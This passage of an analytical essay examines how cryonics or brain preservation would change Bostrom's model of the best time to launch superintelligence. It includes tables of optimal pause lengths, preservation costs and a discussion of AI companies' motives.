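It also assumes that revival and rejuvenation will arrive without superintelligence. If they can't, c is zero and the threshold goes back to 97%. Nobody knows whether slower research by humans with weaker AI would eventually achieve both.

Even for someone who is preserved, 25% is a generous estimate of the chance of revival. The Cryonics Society reports it as doctors' median estimate of that chance, but the doctors estimated only the chance that enough information survives. With the earlier illustrative figures for storage and revival, c is between 8% and 16%, and the threshold is roughly 80% to 90%.

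Discounting further reduces the value of preservation. If revival takes a century, a 3% discount rate cuts that value by about 95%, so universal preservation at c = 25% lowers the 44% threshold by only about one point. But it seems odd to discount a wait the patient never experiences. If people discount only the years they live through, the threshold falls to about 33%.

### How much longer could society wait?

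Bostrom doesn't model preservation, but he does model a sharp fall in deaths before superintelligence is launched. In that version, the death rate drops to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, so people are already as safe from ordinary death as a successful launch would make them. The table shows the best pause after AGI arrives, assuming it arrives in five years and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The starting risk is today's risk.

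| Starting risk | Ordinary death rate, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 13.6 years | 29.4 years |

Safer lives justify longer pauses, especially when the risk is high. But the pauses don't become endless, because safety research achieves most of its gains soon after AGI arrives and because people are still waiting for the better life that Bostrom assumes superintelligence would bring. (Part of the difference in the last column comes from the lower discount rate.)

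These results are an upper limit on what preservation could do. The drop to one in 1,400 prevents about 97% of deaths, whereas universal preservation with a 25% chance of revival would in effect undo only a quarter of them. Patients also don't get to live the years they spend in storage.

Adding preservation to Bostrom's simple timing model gives a more realistic figure. Suppose that everyone who dies before the launch is preserved, and a quarter of them return if it succeeds. Nobody returns if it fails. With the risk of catastrophe falling by a tenth each year and no discounting, the best waits are:

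| Starting risk | Bostrom's constant death rate | The same, with preservation | Rising death rate | The same, with preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 8.1 years | 10.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 12.4 years | 14.7 years | 17.0 years |

In all four comparisons, preserving everyone who dies justifies waiting two to three years longer. That could matter a great deal if those years came just after AGI arrived, when safety research may be most productive. But if only one dying person in a hundred were preserved, the extra wait would be little more than a week at Bostrom's death rate.

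### Can preservation become common enough?

When a reader of the paper raised cryonics as an alternative, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the timeline to superintelligence that is best for existing people. He thinks there is a "somewhat decent chance" that preservation has been good enough for decades. But hardly anyone has signed up, and he called the social obstacles formidable, including that patients would leave their own society and wake up in another.

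Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have preserved about as many people in fifty years as die worldwide every four minutes. At the Cryonics Institute's lowest price of $28,000, preserving everyone who dies would cost around $1.7 trillion a year. Prices would surely fall with so many customers, but many people would still die too suddenly for a team to reach them.

If AGI arrives around 2030, there is no realistic way to make preservation common first. Proof that preservation works could affect the case for speed sooner. Bostrom notes that people who could foresee a big fall in death rates would have a reason to wait even before it happened. In his example, if age-related decline were to drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry the same risk of death as less than ten years at today's rates. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, the researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved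 brain expect to succeed within five years. If they did, more people might take preservation seriously, but they would still need access to it.

A defender of the reply might say that preservation only has to be available. If dying people were offered it for free and refused, it would be harder to argue that everyone else should risk extinction to save them. This argument has some force against someone who wants society to take a 50% risk of extinction but won't take a harmless 25% chance of survival. It has much less force against people who refuse because they don't believe preservation works, and they may well be right.

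Bostrom would rather see progress in longevity medicine than in cryonics, because people would accept it more easily and it would keep them alive and among their families. Neither would protect anyone from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom adds that if people could somehow be safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

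### Would AI companies slow down?

Zeleznikow-Johnston concedes that fear of death probably doesn't drive the AI companies. Their leaders are middle-aged and can expect decades more of ordinary life, so money and power seem more likely motives. He thinks the argument about saving lives matters because companies can use it in public, where "We can't slow down, people are dying" sounds much better than admitting they want control of the most powerful technology ever built.

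If he is right about their motives, removing the excuse may not change what they do. A company could cite foreign competition or economic growth instead of the dying. Preservation is more likely to influence people who sincerely want faster cures, such as patients and their families, and the politicians who answer to them.

*Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a February 2026 commentary on the paper, predicts a period when AI-designed treatments look extremely promising and the public debates whether to rush. It adds that many Western politicians are old, which gives them a personal reason to hurry. Credible preservation might calm that debate a little, but there is no direct evidence for this because too few people have signed up for cryonics to test it.

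### Is this a reason to sign up?

One more person signing up for cryonics won't change how fast anyone builds AI, though that person can still benefit. Someone who wants preservation to reduce the pressure to build AI quickly would probably do more by funding research or campaigning for hospitals to offer it. They can support that work and still decide that cryonics is a bad purchase for them.

A reader noticed that Bostrom's arithmetic makes a good case for cryonics for an individual if the chance of AI catastrophe is replaced with the chance that cryonics fails. In life expectancy alone, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, more than the average person has left. Cryonics offers that chance without risking the remaining 40 years or anybody else's life. Anyone convinced by the argument for haste should therefore find cryonics at least as attractive, unless they think its chance of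 working is far below 3%.

Cryonics membership could also change which AI policy is in a person's own interest. Take an 80-year-old with an 8% chance of dying each year, and suppose that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the simple timing model, the best launch date for this person is about a year and a half away with no chance of revival after death, and more than three and a half years away with a 25% chance.
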